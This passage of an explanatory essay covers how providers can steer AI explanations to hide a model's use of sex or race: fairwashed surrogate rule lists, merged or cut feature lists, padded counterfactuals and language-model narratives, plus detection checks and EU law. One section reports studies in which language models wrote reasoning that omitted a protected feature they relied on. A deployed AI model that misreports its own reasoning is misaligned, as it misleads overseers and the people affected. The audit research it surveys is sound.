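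Reruns seldom remove a feature that dominates the decision, and this is the limit that matters most for Alice. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues trained a model to imitate the COMPAS risk scores and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants rated high risk. Race and age were among the five features LIME consistently selected for both, so rerunning it would not have let Bob remove race. The test covered only two people and one model, but a simulation by Zhou and colleagues had a similar result. They used a formula in which one feature clearly mattered most and two pairs of features had nearly equal weight. LIME put the same feature first in all 20 runs, and only the order within each pair varied.

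Reruns are much more likely to hide a sensitive feature with a moderate influence, particularly if it sits third or fourth on a list that the bank cuts off at three. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. The SHAP study counts changes of any feature, in either direction, so its rates don't show how often sex, for example, leaves the top three. To find out, someone would have to rerun a standard program a few hundred times for each refused applicant and count the runs in which sex or race drops off the list. At ten seconds a run, 200 runs for each of 100 applicants would take a little over two days.

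## Presenting a simpler model as the explanation

A provider has more freedom with a surrogate than with a standard method, because it trains the surrogate itself and decides what to train it for. With a standard method, even one it steers, it has to work with what the method returns. To build a surrogate, the provider runs the complex model on a set of applicants and trains a simpler model to reproduce that model's answers. The surrogate is usually a small decision tree or a rule list, which is a short series of if-then rules read from the top. The first rule that fits the applicant decides the case, and a default answer covers anyone whom no rule fits.

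Bob's model holds only women to its thresholds for income and years worked, but he could give Alice this rule list as his explanation of it:

1. If income is below the threshold, refuse.
2. If years worked are below the threshold, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The list matches the real model's decision for every woman and for every man who clears both thresholds. It is wrong only about men who miss a threshold, whom the real model approves. If they make up 5% of applicants, the list's fidelity is 95%. Alice could check it against her own refusal and the decision on every other woman she knows without finding a mistake.

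### Searching for a rule list that looks fair

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for such lists. They use "fairwashing" for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. In their main scenario, a group of people complains about unfair decisions and the company must explain all those decisions with one rule list. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable answers.

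LaundryML builds on CORELS, an existing program that finds the best rule list for a given score. The score in LaundryML, where lower is better, is

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λK

Here the error is the share of people for whom the list and the complex model disagree, K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule. The company sets β, between 0 and 1, to decide how much looking fair counts. Suppose one list has an error of 5% and a gap of 0.17, and another of the same length has an error of 10% and a gap of 0.05. With β at 0.1, the first list scores better (0.062 against 0.095, where lower is better). With β at 0.5, the second scores better (0.075 against 0.11).

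The search then runs as follows:

1. Run the complex model on everyone in the complaining group and store its answers.
2. Find the rule list with the best score.
3. For each condition in that list, such as "income below €35,000", ban the condition and search again. Each search gives the best list that manages without it.
4. Take the best of the lists found so far that the program has not yet processed, save it, and repeat step 3 on it.
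5. Stop after a set number of lists (50 in the experiments).

The company can then choose from the saved lists by any criterion, including reading them and picking the one it likes.

Aïvodji and colleagues ran this against random forests trained on two datasets, with 12 combinations of β and λ for each. From the results they kept the lists with at most half the model's unfairness and picked the most faithful:

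| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap in the model | Gap in the rule list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (32,561 people) | women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS (6,167 defendants) | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by importance, on the models and the lists. Gender fell from second in the model to last in the list on Adult Income, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth on COMPAS. A careful auditor would probably reject the COMPAS list, though, because it gives the wrong answer for one defendant in four.

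A second version of LaundryML explains a single decision. It fits rule lists to the people most similar to the applicant (the nearest 10% of the group), and the chosen list has to match the model's answer only for the applicant. The experiments covered 2,634 women from Adult Income with an unfavourable prediction and a gap of more than 0.05 among the people similar to them. With β at 0.9, the program found a list with no gap for each of them. For each of 285 Black defendants in COMPAS, it found a list with at most half the gap. But this test is easy to pass, because a list that gives everyone the unfavourable prediction matches the model's answer for any woman who received one and has no gap between men and women.

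### How few answers have to change

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still hide a large gap in how a model treats two groups. If a model refuses 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, the gap in refusal rates is 20 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 20 of the refused women and otherwise matches the model shows no gap. It differs from the model on 20 of the 200 applicants, so its fidelity is 90%.

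Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are women and the refusal rates stay the same. Changing the same 20 answers closes the gap, but these are now only 2% of all answers. In general, the smallest share of answers that has to change is the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of applicants.

| Women's share of applicants | Highest fidelity with the 20-point gap erased | Highest fidelity with the gap halved |
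|---|---|---|
| One half | 90% | 95% |
| One third | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| One tenth | 98% | 99% |

These figures are a best case for the provider, because a real surrogate can't change answers at will. To approve 20 particular women, a rule list needs a condition that fits them, and that condition will usually fit other people too. A short list also makes mistakes that have nothing to do with fairness. About a third of the people in Adult Income are women, so in theory changing a little over 2% of answers could have cut the gap from 0.13 to 0.058, but the best list LaundryML found changed 9.2%.

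A fidelity figure also means little unless it is compared with the fidelity of a trivial surrogate. A rule list that refuses everyone has no gap, and its fidelity equals the model's refusal rate. Roughly a quarter of the people in Adult Income earn more than $50,000, so answering "no" for everyone would match an accurate model about four times out of five. The list with 90.8% fidelity is therefore only about halfway between a trivial surrogate and a perfect one.

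A surrogate's high fidelity can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that simple surrogates could closely match a neural network's outputs yet lose the accuracy gains that set the network apart from simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### New applicants and updated models

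A surrogate tailored to one group of complainants might fail on the next group, or after the bank updates its model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested both possibilities on four datasets, with four kinds of complex model, three kinds of surrogate and four definitions of unfairness. One run of the attack took about five minutes on a single processor.

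They first checked how much fidelity a provider gives up. These are the results for logistic regression surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness:

| Dataset | Fidelity, across models and definitions of unfairness |
|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | above 96% |
| Adult Income | above 92% |
| Default Credit (29,986 Taiwanese credit card users) | above 90% |
| COMPAS | above 81% |

The Default Credit result shows little because the models' gaps were already at most 0.04. COMPAS is the hardest test, with gaps of 0.14 to 0.31, and it had the lowest fidelity.

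The researchers then tested the surrogates on people whose data the provider had not used to build them. Fidelity and unfairness were similar to before. An auditor who tested the explanation on a second group of applicants would catch only the minority of surrogates whose fidelity drops a lot.

To study model updates, they built a surrogate for one model and compared it with the others. On Adult Income, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93 to 95% fidelity to three other types of model. But there was little unfairness to hide in this example. Unfairness was measured as the gap in how often men and women wrongly get a high-income prediction. The provider had to keep the surrogate's gap to 0.05, and the models' own gap was only 0.06. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that a faithful surrogate stays faithful when the new model behaves much like the old one.

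For an auditor, the most useful part of the 2021 paper is a way to measure how much fairer a surrogate could make the model look. For a given level of fidelity, the method searches all surrogates of one type for the least unfair. If even that one has nearly the same gap as the model, no surrogate of that type and fidelity could have made the model look much fairer. The range of possible gaps was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, so fairwashing is easier on Adult Income. A wide range shows only that the provider could have fairwashed the model.

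### Leaving race and gender out of the rules

LaundryML hides a gap in outcomes. A provider may care more about hiding the model's use of a feature, and even perfect fidelity doesn't prevent that. Suppose all the women who apply to a bank work part-time and all the men work full-time. A model that refuses women and a surrogate that refuses part-timers then make identical decisions. The surrogate has 100% fidelity and the same gap in outcomes as the model, but it doesn't use gender.

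Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove a more general version. If the other features are good enough to reconstruct the sensitive ones, there is a faithful surrogate that omits the sensitive ones. They then test whether such surrogates mislead people.

Their participants were 47 law students who all reported at least some familiarity with how judges decide on bail. The researchers first showed them the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 US defendants and asked which ones a model should and should not use. The students' clearest choices were to exclude race and gender and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

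The researchers then built a model the students ought to distrust, one that used race and gender but ignored both features the students wanted. The model was a readable set of nested if-then rules, so the students could judge it directly. To build the surrogates, the researchers deleted every candidate rule that mentioned an unwanted feature and rewarded the program for including the wanted ones. Deleting those rules resembles barring gender from DiCE's search.

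In the main test, 41 students each saw either the model or one of three surrogates, together with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
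| Surrogate 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Students' trust depended almost entirely on whether they saw race and gender in the rules, as the reasons they gave confirm. This was true even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Besides omitting features, Surrogate 3 gave the defendant's jail and court record as a reason, though the model never used either feature.

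Each version had only about ten students, so the paper's headline figure, that surrogate 3 made trust 9.8 times as likely, rests on a single student who trusted the model itself. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is still too large to put down to chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. It is unclear how far the result extends to judges, or to auditors whose job is to be suspicious.

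The other six students could explore the model by asking for different explanations of it, including ones that set out its rules separately by race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the provider's control over which explanation people see strongly affects whether they trust the model.

### Comparing fidelity between groups

Bob's rule list agrees with his model on every woman but, if half of the applicants are men, on only 90% of the men. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes FRAUD-Detect, a check for this kind of difference. The auditor needs the model's decisions and the surrogate's answers for the same set of people, and each person's group.

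For each group, the check calculates four rates: how often the surrogate approves people the model approved, how often it refuses them, and the same two rates for people the model refused. It then compares the two groups' rates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The result is 0 if the groups' rates are identical. If the result exceeds a threshold chosen by the auditor, the check reports fairwashing.

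Suppose a model approves 60% of women and 80% of men, and the groups are the same size. An unsteered surrogate approves 90% of the people the model approved and 10% of those it refused, in both groups. A steered surrogate does the same for men, but approves 95% of the women the model approved and 30% of the women it refused.

| | Women approved | Men approved | Gap | Fidelity | FRAUD-Detect score |
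|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 80% | 20 points | | |
| Honest surrogate | 58% | 74% | 16 points | 90% | 0 |
| Steered surrogate | 69% | 74% | 5 points | 87.5% | 0.17 |

Even the honest surrogate understates the gap. Shamsabadi and colleagues show that this always happens when a surrogate is imperfect but equally accurate for both groups. The surrogate's gap equals the model's gap multiplied by the first rate minus the second, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A smaller gap in the surrogate therefore does not prove intent, which is why the check compares the rates instead.

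The check catches the steered surrogate at a threshold of 0.1 but passes it at 0.2, so the result depends heavily on the threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this with a provider that knows about the check and looks for the least unfair surrogate that will pass it. On COMPAS, one model had an unfairness gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider found a faithful surrogate with no gap that passed the check. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could reach was 0.107.

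The paper concludes that the check is robust against an informed provider. That seems too generous, because at the stricter threshold the provider still hid half of the gap. The stricter threshold also has a drawback. On COMPAS, surrogates with what the paper counts as 5% fairwashing had average scores of 0.10 to 0.17, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag many mild cases. On Bank Marketing, even 50% fairwashing gave average scores of only 0.03 to 0.06, so the same threshold would miss nearly all of it. An auditor would have to set the threshold separately for each dataset, without knowing what an honest surrogate would have scored.

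Honest explanations also differ in quality between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured ordinary post-hoc explanations on four datasets and found differences in fidelity of up to 7% between groups. A provider accused of fairwashing could point to such results and say that its surrogate is merely poor.

The check can't detect the trick that Lakkaraju and Bastani tested. A surrogate that replaces gender with part-time work and agrees with the model on everyone has the same rates as the model for both groups, so it scores 0. The gap in outcomes would still be visible. An auditor who has the model's decisions can measure the gap without a surrogate by counting how many women and men the model approved. A surrogate that understates the gap can mislead only people who lack the decisions or don't think to count.

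That leaves the provider with a reason to tamper with the decisions the auditor sees. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a platform that must let an auditor query its model but secretly answers with a fairer surrogate, which replaces the model instead of explaining it. They prove that if the surrogate passes the fairness test, an auditor with no other source of information cannot detect the swap, however many queries it makes.

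They propose comparing the answers with decisions the platform made for real users, collected from a source the platform doesn't control. In a test on Adult Income, the auditor guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 of these comparisons in a total of 750 queries, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to estimate the error rate of its guesses from outside data, such as a census, because a platform that supplied the rate could overstate it enough to pass off the manipulated answers as bad guesses.

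## Filtering, grouping and rewording the explanation

Explanation software often returns a number for every feature, and few applicants would want to read all of them. So after the computation, someone at the bank shortens the list, picks labels and writes sentences, or has a program do it. Bob could run a standard method once with its default settings, keep the full output on file, and still control what Alice reads.

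Suppose the bank has moved to a model with five features, and SHAP gives these values for Alice's refusal:

| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Sex | −0.15 |
| Debt | −0.12 |
| Income | −0.10 |
| Job tenure | −0.08 |
| Age | +0.09 |

The values add up to −0.36, the difference between her score and the average applicant's. Sex has the largest value, and a notice with room for three reasons would list sex, debt and income.

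### Cutting the list

Cutting a list to its largest entries is common. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short stories that covered only the most important features. Some of the lay readers they surveyed objected that the stories covered too few features.

A cut removes a sensitive feature only if that feature ranks low enough. If the value for sex were −0.07, it would be the weakest of the four reasons against Alice, and a three-reason notice would leave it out. At −0.15 it survives any cut. A bank that fixes one length for all its notices can't aim the cut at particular people, while a bank that varies the length can. (The next section covers legal rules on how many reasons to state.)

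Bob can also filter features by kind instead of size, dropping those Alice cannot change. That removes sex and age, so the notice lists debt, income and job tenure. As with barring features from a counterfactual search, the list can serve as advice but not as "the main reasons for our decision", because sex had more weight in the decision than any of the three.

### Merging features

Bob has a neater option. He can add the value for sex to the value for age, which counted in Alice's favour, and call the pair "personal circumstances":

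| Reason | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Debt | −0.12 |
| Income | −0.10 |
| Job tenure | −0.08 |
| Personal circumstances | −0.06 |

The total is still −0.36. A three-reason notice now lists debt, income and job tenure, and nothing in it is false. Adding SHAP values together is also accepted practice, and analysts do it routinely when a model has split one feature, such as occupation, into several columns. If Bob reran SHAP with sex and age as a single feature, he would get the same −0.06 unless the model combines the two with some third feature.

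This trick works only when the merged values have opposite signs. If an applicant's age had counted against her by 0.09, the merged value would be −0.24, and "personal circumstances" would come first in the notice. She still wouldn't learn that her sex counted, but she might well ask which circumstances the bank meant.

The ranking also depends on the order of the steps. Refusal notices normally give only reasons against the applicant. If the bank drops the favourable features before merging, age is removed, and "personal circumstances" keeps its full −0.15 and ranks first. If the bank merges first, the group falls to fourth place. Ranking groups by the sum of their features' absolute values would also put "personal circumstances" first, at 0.24. Any of these methods could appear in a procedure manual without attracting notice.

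The merged list would score better on a check of how much the notice leaves out. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports that the system's written explanations covered 94.2% of the SHAP weight. Alice's three largest features carry 0.37 of the total 0.54 by absolute value, or 69%. After the merger, the three listed reasons carry 0.30 of 0.36, or 83%. The score improves because sex and age partly cancel out in the merger, which shrinks the total.

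Broad labels also have honest uses. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) imagine a platform that sells advertising space next to explanations. They suggest that it might replace a statement about earning $4,000 more a month with "increase in income". This may protect the applicant's privacy, but it gives her much less to act on.

### Adding features that don't matter

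Greene and colleagues also consider padding, which they call "spam explanations". On their imagined platform, advertisers pay more to appear beside some features than others, so a lender earns more if it adds an expensive feature to every explanation.

They simulated this with the German credit data, using DiCE to generate counterfactuals for 330 applicants and adding "telephone" to every counterfactual that lacked it. At an estimated 75.5 million US credit card applications a year, this raised simulated revenue from $4.5 million to $11.2 million, or by 151%. The increase is this large mostly because they assumed that a click tied to "telephone" or one of three other features is worth ten times as much as any other click. They had no real prices to use because the market was hypothetical.

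A counterfactual padded with unnecessary changes usually still works. If €10,000 more income and two more years of work would get Alice the loan, the same changes plus a telephone probably would too, though Greene and colleagues note that this can fail when the model is not linear. Padding makes Alice spend money and effort she doesn't need to, and it obscures which changes mattered. Anyone with access to the model can detect padding by undoing each change in turn and checking whether the model still approves the loan.

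Padding a list of attributions is harder to object to because every entry is genuine. For example, a bank whose model uses forty features could list all forty in alphabetical order.

### Turning the numbers into prose

Bob could write to Alice: "Several factors affected your application, among them your level of debt, your income and your time in your current job." This is true even if sex was first on the original list, because the sentence doesn't give the size or order of the factors' effects, and "among them" allows for factors it leaves out.

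A language model can write such text. In one survey by Martens and colleagues, 66 lay respondents found the GPT-4 stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. In another, 68 people had to pick the sentence that best summarised why someone got a good or poor credit assessment, and they were right 83.8% of the time with a story and 33.8% with a SHAP chart.

A convincing story can still be wrong. In the paper's loan example, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant owned his house, although he was listed as a renter in the data.

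*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) presents an automatic check of whether a story matches its SHAP table. A second language model reads the story and extracts each feature's importance rank, whether it counted for or against, and its value. A program then compares these with the table. The check flagged all 60 stories that a model had written from scrambled tables. It also flagged 8 of 60 stories by human writers, and 7 of those did contain mistakes or wording too ambiguous to judge.

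Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used this kind of check on five language models. Each wrote 400 stories explaining unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education, based on the three features with the largest SHAP values:

| Model | Value correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
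| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the mistakes about direction, the model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. The two small models made this mistake with more than half of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods, because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values.

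In data on Saudi employees, for example, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Women in the data were twice as likely as men to have experience in that range. The model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

Errors of this kind help the provider even when nobody intends them, because they make a refusal look better founded than it was. A bank that picks a cheap writing model to save money will send more of them.

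*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) found that automatic correction reduced errors. The study started with the worst of four batches of stories by a DeepSeek model, in which about 30 of 100 stories contained an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then revised them using a list of the mistakes, which left 6 flawed stories after one revision and 3 after two. When He and Martens added a reviewer that asked for smoother prose, the order of the features became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

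### Steering the writer with a prompt

The order of reasons also depends on the prompt. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave four models the same data with either a detailed prompt or a minimal one. The models got the order right for 82 to 93% of features with the detailed prompt and for 64 to 80% with the minimal one. A bank could choose the minimal prompt for its simplicity and would then have less accurately ordered letters to pick from. Martens and colleagues kept GPT-4's first answer each time, but note that repeating the prompt and choosing among the answers would probably improve their results. Bob could also repeat the prompt and choose the answer that suits him, as he could with a random explanation method.

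A prompt can also hide that an explanation was shortened. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the prompt it used to turn attributions into a sentence. The model had to write exactly one concise sentence, add no facts, and mention neither scores nor that it had received only the top few features. These rules are sensible for readable text, but the reader cannot tell how much was left out.

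Another choice is whether to tell the writing model the person's sex or race. Van den Bulck and colleagues did so in some runs and not in others, although their decision models did not use these features. With race in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of the non-white law school applicants that gender and race had played no role, compared with 12% of the white applicants. The stories were limited to 250 words, so this reassurance left less room for the explanation. Stories for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features, compared with 28.0% when the prompt left race out.

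In the strongest test of whether models follow the data they are given, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the top features and the direction of each one's effect before passing the table to the models. The models mostly wrote what the false table implied, but in 15 to 31% of cases they gave the true direction instead, apparently because it made more sense. A model may correct an implausible claim, such as that scoring goals hurts a football team's chances of an award, but it would probably be less likely to correct a claim that debt mattered more than sex.

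None of these experiments told a model to play down one true reason, as a bank with something to hide would. Such an instruction would probably work, since the models followed much stranger input most of the time.

### Summaries of a model's written reasoning

AI companies make a similar choice about their own products. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the company can show users that text or a summary of it. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed a model-written summary and withheld the full text. The company cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to monitor the unedited reasoning.

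Those reasons are different from Bob's, but summarizing involves the same cutting, merging and rewording. A user who sees only the summary can't compare it with the full text, but the company can. It could apply the check that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues built for SHAP stories, extracting the reasons from both texts and counting those that went missing or changed direction in the summary.

Even a perfect summary would have the same faults as the original, because written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produced an answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) tested this by removing a protected feature from the prompt to see whether the answer changed. Models sometimes relied on the feature even when told not to, and wrote reasoning that never mentioned it. This is the same omission as in Bob's letter, but it happens before anyone edits the explanation.

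*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps other models predict what it will do in related cases. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% from small ones, misled every predictor. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Even an accurate summary of that explanation would leave out gender.

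### What the wording does to readers

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, measured how much an explanation's style matters. They asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prompts for the three styles differed only in their last instruction.

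People who saw a neutral explanation followed the prediction more often than those who saw the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate, and much of the extra agreement was on cases where GPT-4o was wrong. More persuasive wording did not increase agreement further, and the extreme version mainly slowed people down.

In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 people rated their trust in answers with different kinds of explanation. Trust in wrong answers with a crafted explanation was almost as high as trust in right answers with an ordinary one. That comparison shows that people could not tell the two apart, but it doesn't show how much the crafting contributed. Comparing the styles reveals more about the effect of wording. Trust in wrong answers held up best when the explanation resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone, and fell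 sharply when the style didn't suit the subject.

Both studies suggest that Bob would do best with a calm, plain letter, the kind an honest bank would also send. But their participants judged questions about other people or general knowledge, and Alice may be more suspicious of a letter about her own refusal.

### Where editing becomes falsification

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, go beyond selecting and rewording explanations to altering them. They used a program that classifies texts and highlights the words behind each decision. They define omission as setting the relevance of chosen words, such as those related to gender, to zero. They also tried adding random noise to every word's relevance.

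For Alice, omission in this sense means sending her the full table with a 0 next to sex. That 0 is false, and it can be detected because the remaining values add up to −0.21, while her score was 0.36 below average. Leaving the row out of a notice that doesn't claim to be complete is different because it states nothing false, even though Alice learns just as little about the role of sex in her score.

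Schneider and colleagues tested only automatic detectors on omission and noise, and used a cruder deception in their experiment with people. They recruited 200 participants, kept the 140 who seemed to answer seriously, and showed each one 25 verdicts on film reviews. Some were the program's real verdicts and highlighting. For others, the researchers reversed the verdict and highlighted the words that supported the reversed one.

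Participants rated whether the verdict was correct on a scale from 1 to 5, giving real verdicts an average of 3.74 and reversed ones 3.58. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is tiny for a comparison between true and false verdicts. This result doesn't show whether people would notice a missing word.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which an explanation might be deceptive or might only be simplified. Alice's numbers show where it lies:

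| What Bob could write | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| "Your debt, income and job tenure counted against you." | Yes |
| "The main factors were your debt, income and job tenure." | On the merged list, yes; on the computed list, no |
| "Your sex had no effect on the decision." | No |
| "Your age counted against you." | No |

An auditor with the SHAP output could check most of these claims in a minute. To judge the claim about the main factors, the auditor would also have to find out why the bank grouped sex and age together.

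## Providers' motives, legal duties and the record so far

Goethals and colleagues list avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making money as providers' main motives for steering AI explanations. Their scenarios are hypothetical, so they show what a provider could gain but are not evidence that any company has done this.

### Avoiding liability

Bob's letter to Alice is an example of fairwashing, the motive that researchers have studied most. A provider can also use an explanation to shift blame for a mistake. Goethals and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that crashes. The crash would not have happened if the software had recognised the obstacle sooner, the road had been dry, or the person in the driver's seat had braked. The manufacturer can choose to publish only the explanation about the driver, and the software flaw may then go unnoticed in all its other cars.

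Withholding an explanation protects a provider only if the explanation would have helped someone challenge the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the standard kinds of explanation give weak grounds for a challenge. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with €500 more income. She may feel that she and an otherwise identical applicant earning €500 more should get the same answer. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show whether it should have approved her or refused them both.

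Freiesleben and colleagues think a rejected loan applicant would have better grounds to contest the decision if the lender held wrong data about her, if equally good models would have approved her, or if the lender had overlooked facts that would change the decision. They add that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over such evidence.

Their argument covers complaints that a lender misjudged someone by its own standards. Alice's complaint would be different because, if the bank may not use gender at all, she doesn't have to show that she would have repaid the loan, and the explanation Bob withheld directly supports her complaint.

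### Promoting beliefs and deterring applicants

In Goethals and colleagues' example of propaganda, an organisation's model uses employment, language skills, government support, community involvement and other factors to predict how well immigrants will integrate. The organisation wants stricter entry rules, so it publishes explanations that emphasise language and employment and play down the other factors. Readers may take these explanations as findings about immigrants, although even a complete explanation would describe only the model.

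A provider can also use explanations to discourage applicants it doesn't want, even if its model treats them fairly. Suppose an employer's model narrowly rejects two people, aged 30 and 58, and either would have got an interview with one more certificate. The employer tells the younger applicant about the certificate. It tells the older one that six more years as a manager would have got her an interview, which is also true. The younger applicant gets the certificate and reapplies, while the older one gives up.

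Researchers who study this kind of fairness compare how much people in different groups have to change to get a better decision. An examiner who computed the closest counterfactual for each of these applicants would find no difference, because the certificate is enough for both. The difference is only in the letters the employer sent.

### Making money

Greene and colleagues describe one commercial motive in detail. On their imagined platform, each request for an explanation triggers an instant auction in which advertisers bid for the space beside the explanation, as they already do for space on websites. A rejected job applicant reads that he would have got an interview if his CV had included the programming language Python, and sees an advertisement for a Python course beside it.

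Greene and colleagues see some good in funding AI explanations through advertising, which could pay for explanations that people would otherwise never get. In 2023 few companies offered consumers explanations of this kind, and Greene and colleagues suggest that a lack of ways to earn money from them may be a main reason.

But the auction also gives the provider a financial reason to prefer some valid explanations to others. Suppose an applicant would have got an interview with either Python skills or two more years of experience. Advertisers can't sell him experience, so the provider will tell him about Python. Advertisers also have nothing to sell beside "if you had been a man", so a bank paid by them would drop that explanation even if it had no wish to hide it.

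A lender can also profit without advertisers by choosing which interest rate an explanation aims at, as in the earlier example. Suppose Alice could borrow €10,000 for five years at 12% if she earned €5,000 more, or at 6% if she also paid off some debt. She would pay about €3,350 in interest at 12% and €1,600 at 6%. A letter that mentions only the extra income is valid, because following it gets her a loan. The bank would collect about €1,750 more at 12%, although some of that would cover the higher risk of lending to someone in debt. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could instead let the applicant choose which rate to aim for.

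Other businesses face similar temptations. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a hospital might prefer explanations that support expensive treatments, while an insurer might prefer ones that support cheap treatments. A social media platform might give users the explanations that best fit what they already believe, to keep them on the site.

### Innocent reasons to choose

A provider with no such motive still has to choose which explanation to give. It may pick one the applicant can act on, or keep the letter short because a full account of the model would overwhelm her. Goethals and colleagues add that a provider with good intentions might leave out explanations that reinforce stereotypes, but they doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision.

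Protecting the model is another legitimate reason, because every explanation reveals something about it. The closest counterfactual to an application usually lies on the boundary between refusal and approval. If Bob's model were a weighted sum of three inputs with a cut-off, that boundary would be a plane, and Alice could usually work out the whole rule from three such counterfactuals, because three points are enough to fix a plane. A complex model would take far more counterfactuals, but customers can pool their letters. Barocas and colleagues expect that companies won't adopt explanation methods that reveal their models.

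Keeping the formula secret is a good reason to send few explanations, but it doesn't justify choosing one explanation over another. For example, "If you had been a man" reveals no more of the formula than "if you had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years".

### What EU law leaves to the provider

A provider with innocent motives and a self-interested one can send an applicant the same letter, so the applicant's protection depends partly on how much choice the law leaves providers over the explanation.

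| Rule | Explanation method | Number of reasons | Ranking of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Open | Open | Open |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Open | Open | Open |
| US Regulation B | Two suggested, neither required | Open, usually up to four | By distance below an average, with a choice of two averages |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. Legal scholars argued for years about whether this right included an explanation of the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in February 2025 (case C-203/22).

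The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. She had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, although her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

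The Court answered that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a formula alone would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could satisfy this requirement.

This last option resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the Court didn't specify which differences a company has to report. Bob could argue that citing €10,000 and two more years of work satisfies the ruling. Alice's lawyer could reply that the model also used gender, so Bob should have told her what a different gender would have changed. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a surrogate that gives reasons the model never used, like the one in the bail experiment that cited defendants' court records. They less clearly rule out a true explanation that leaves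 something out.

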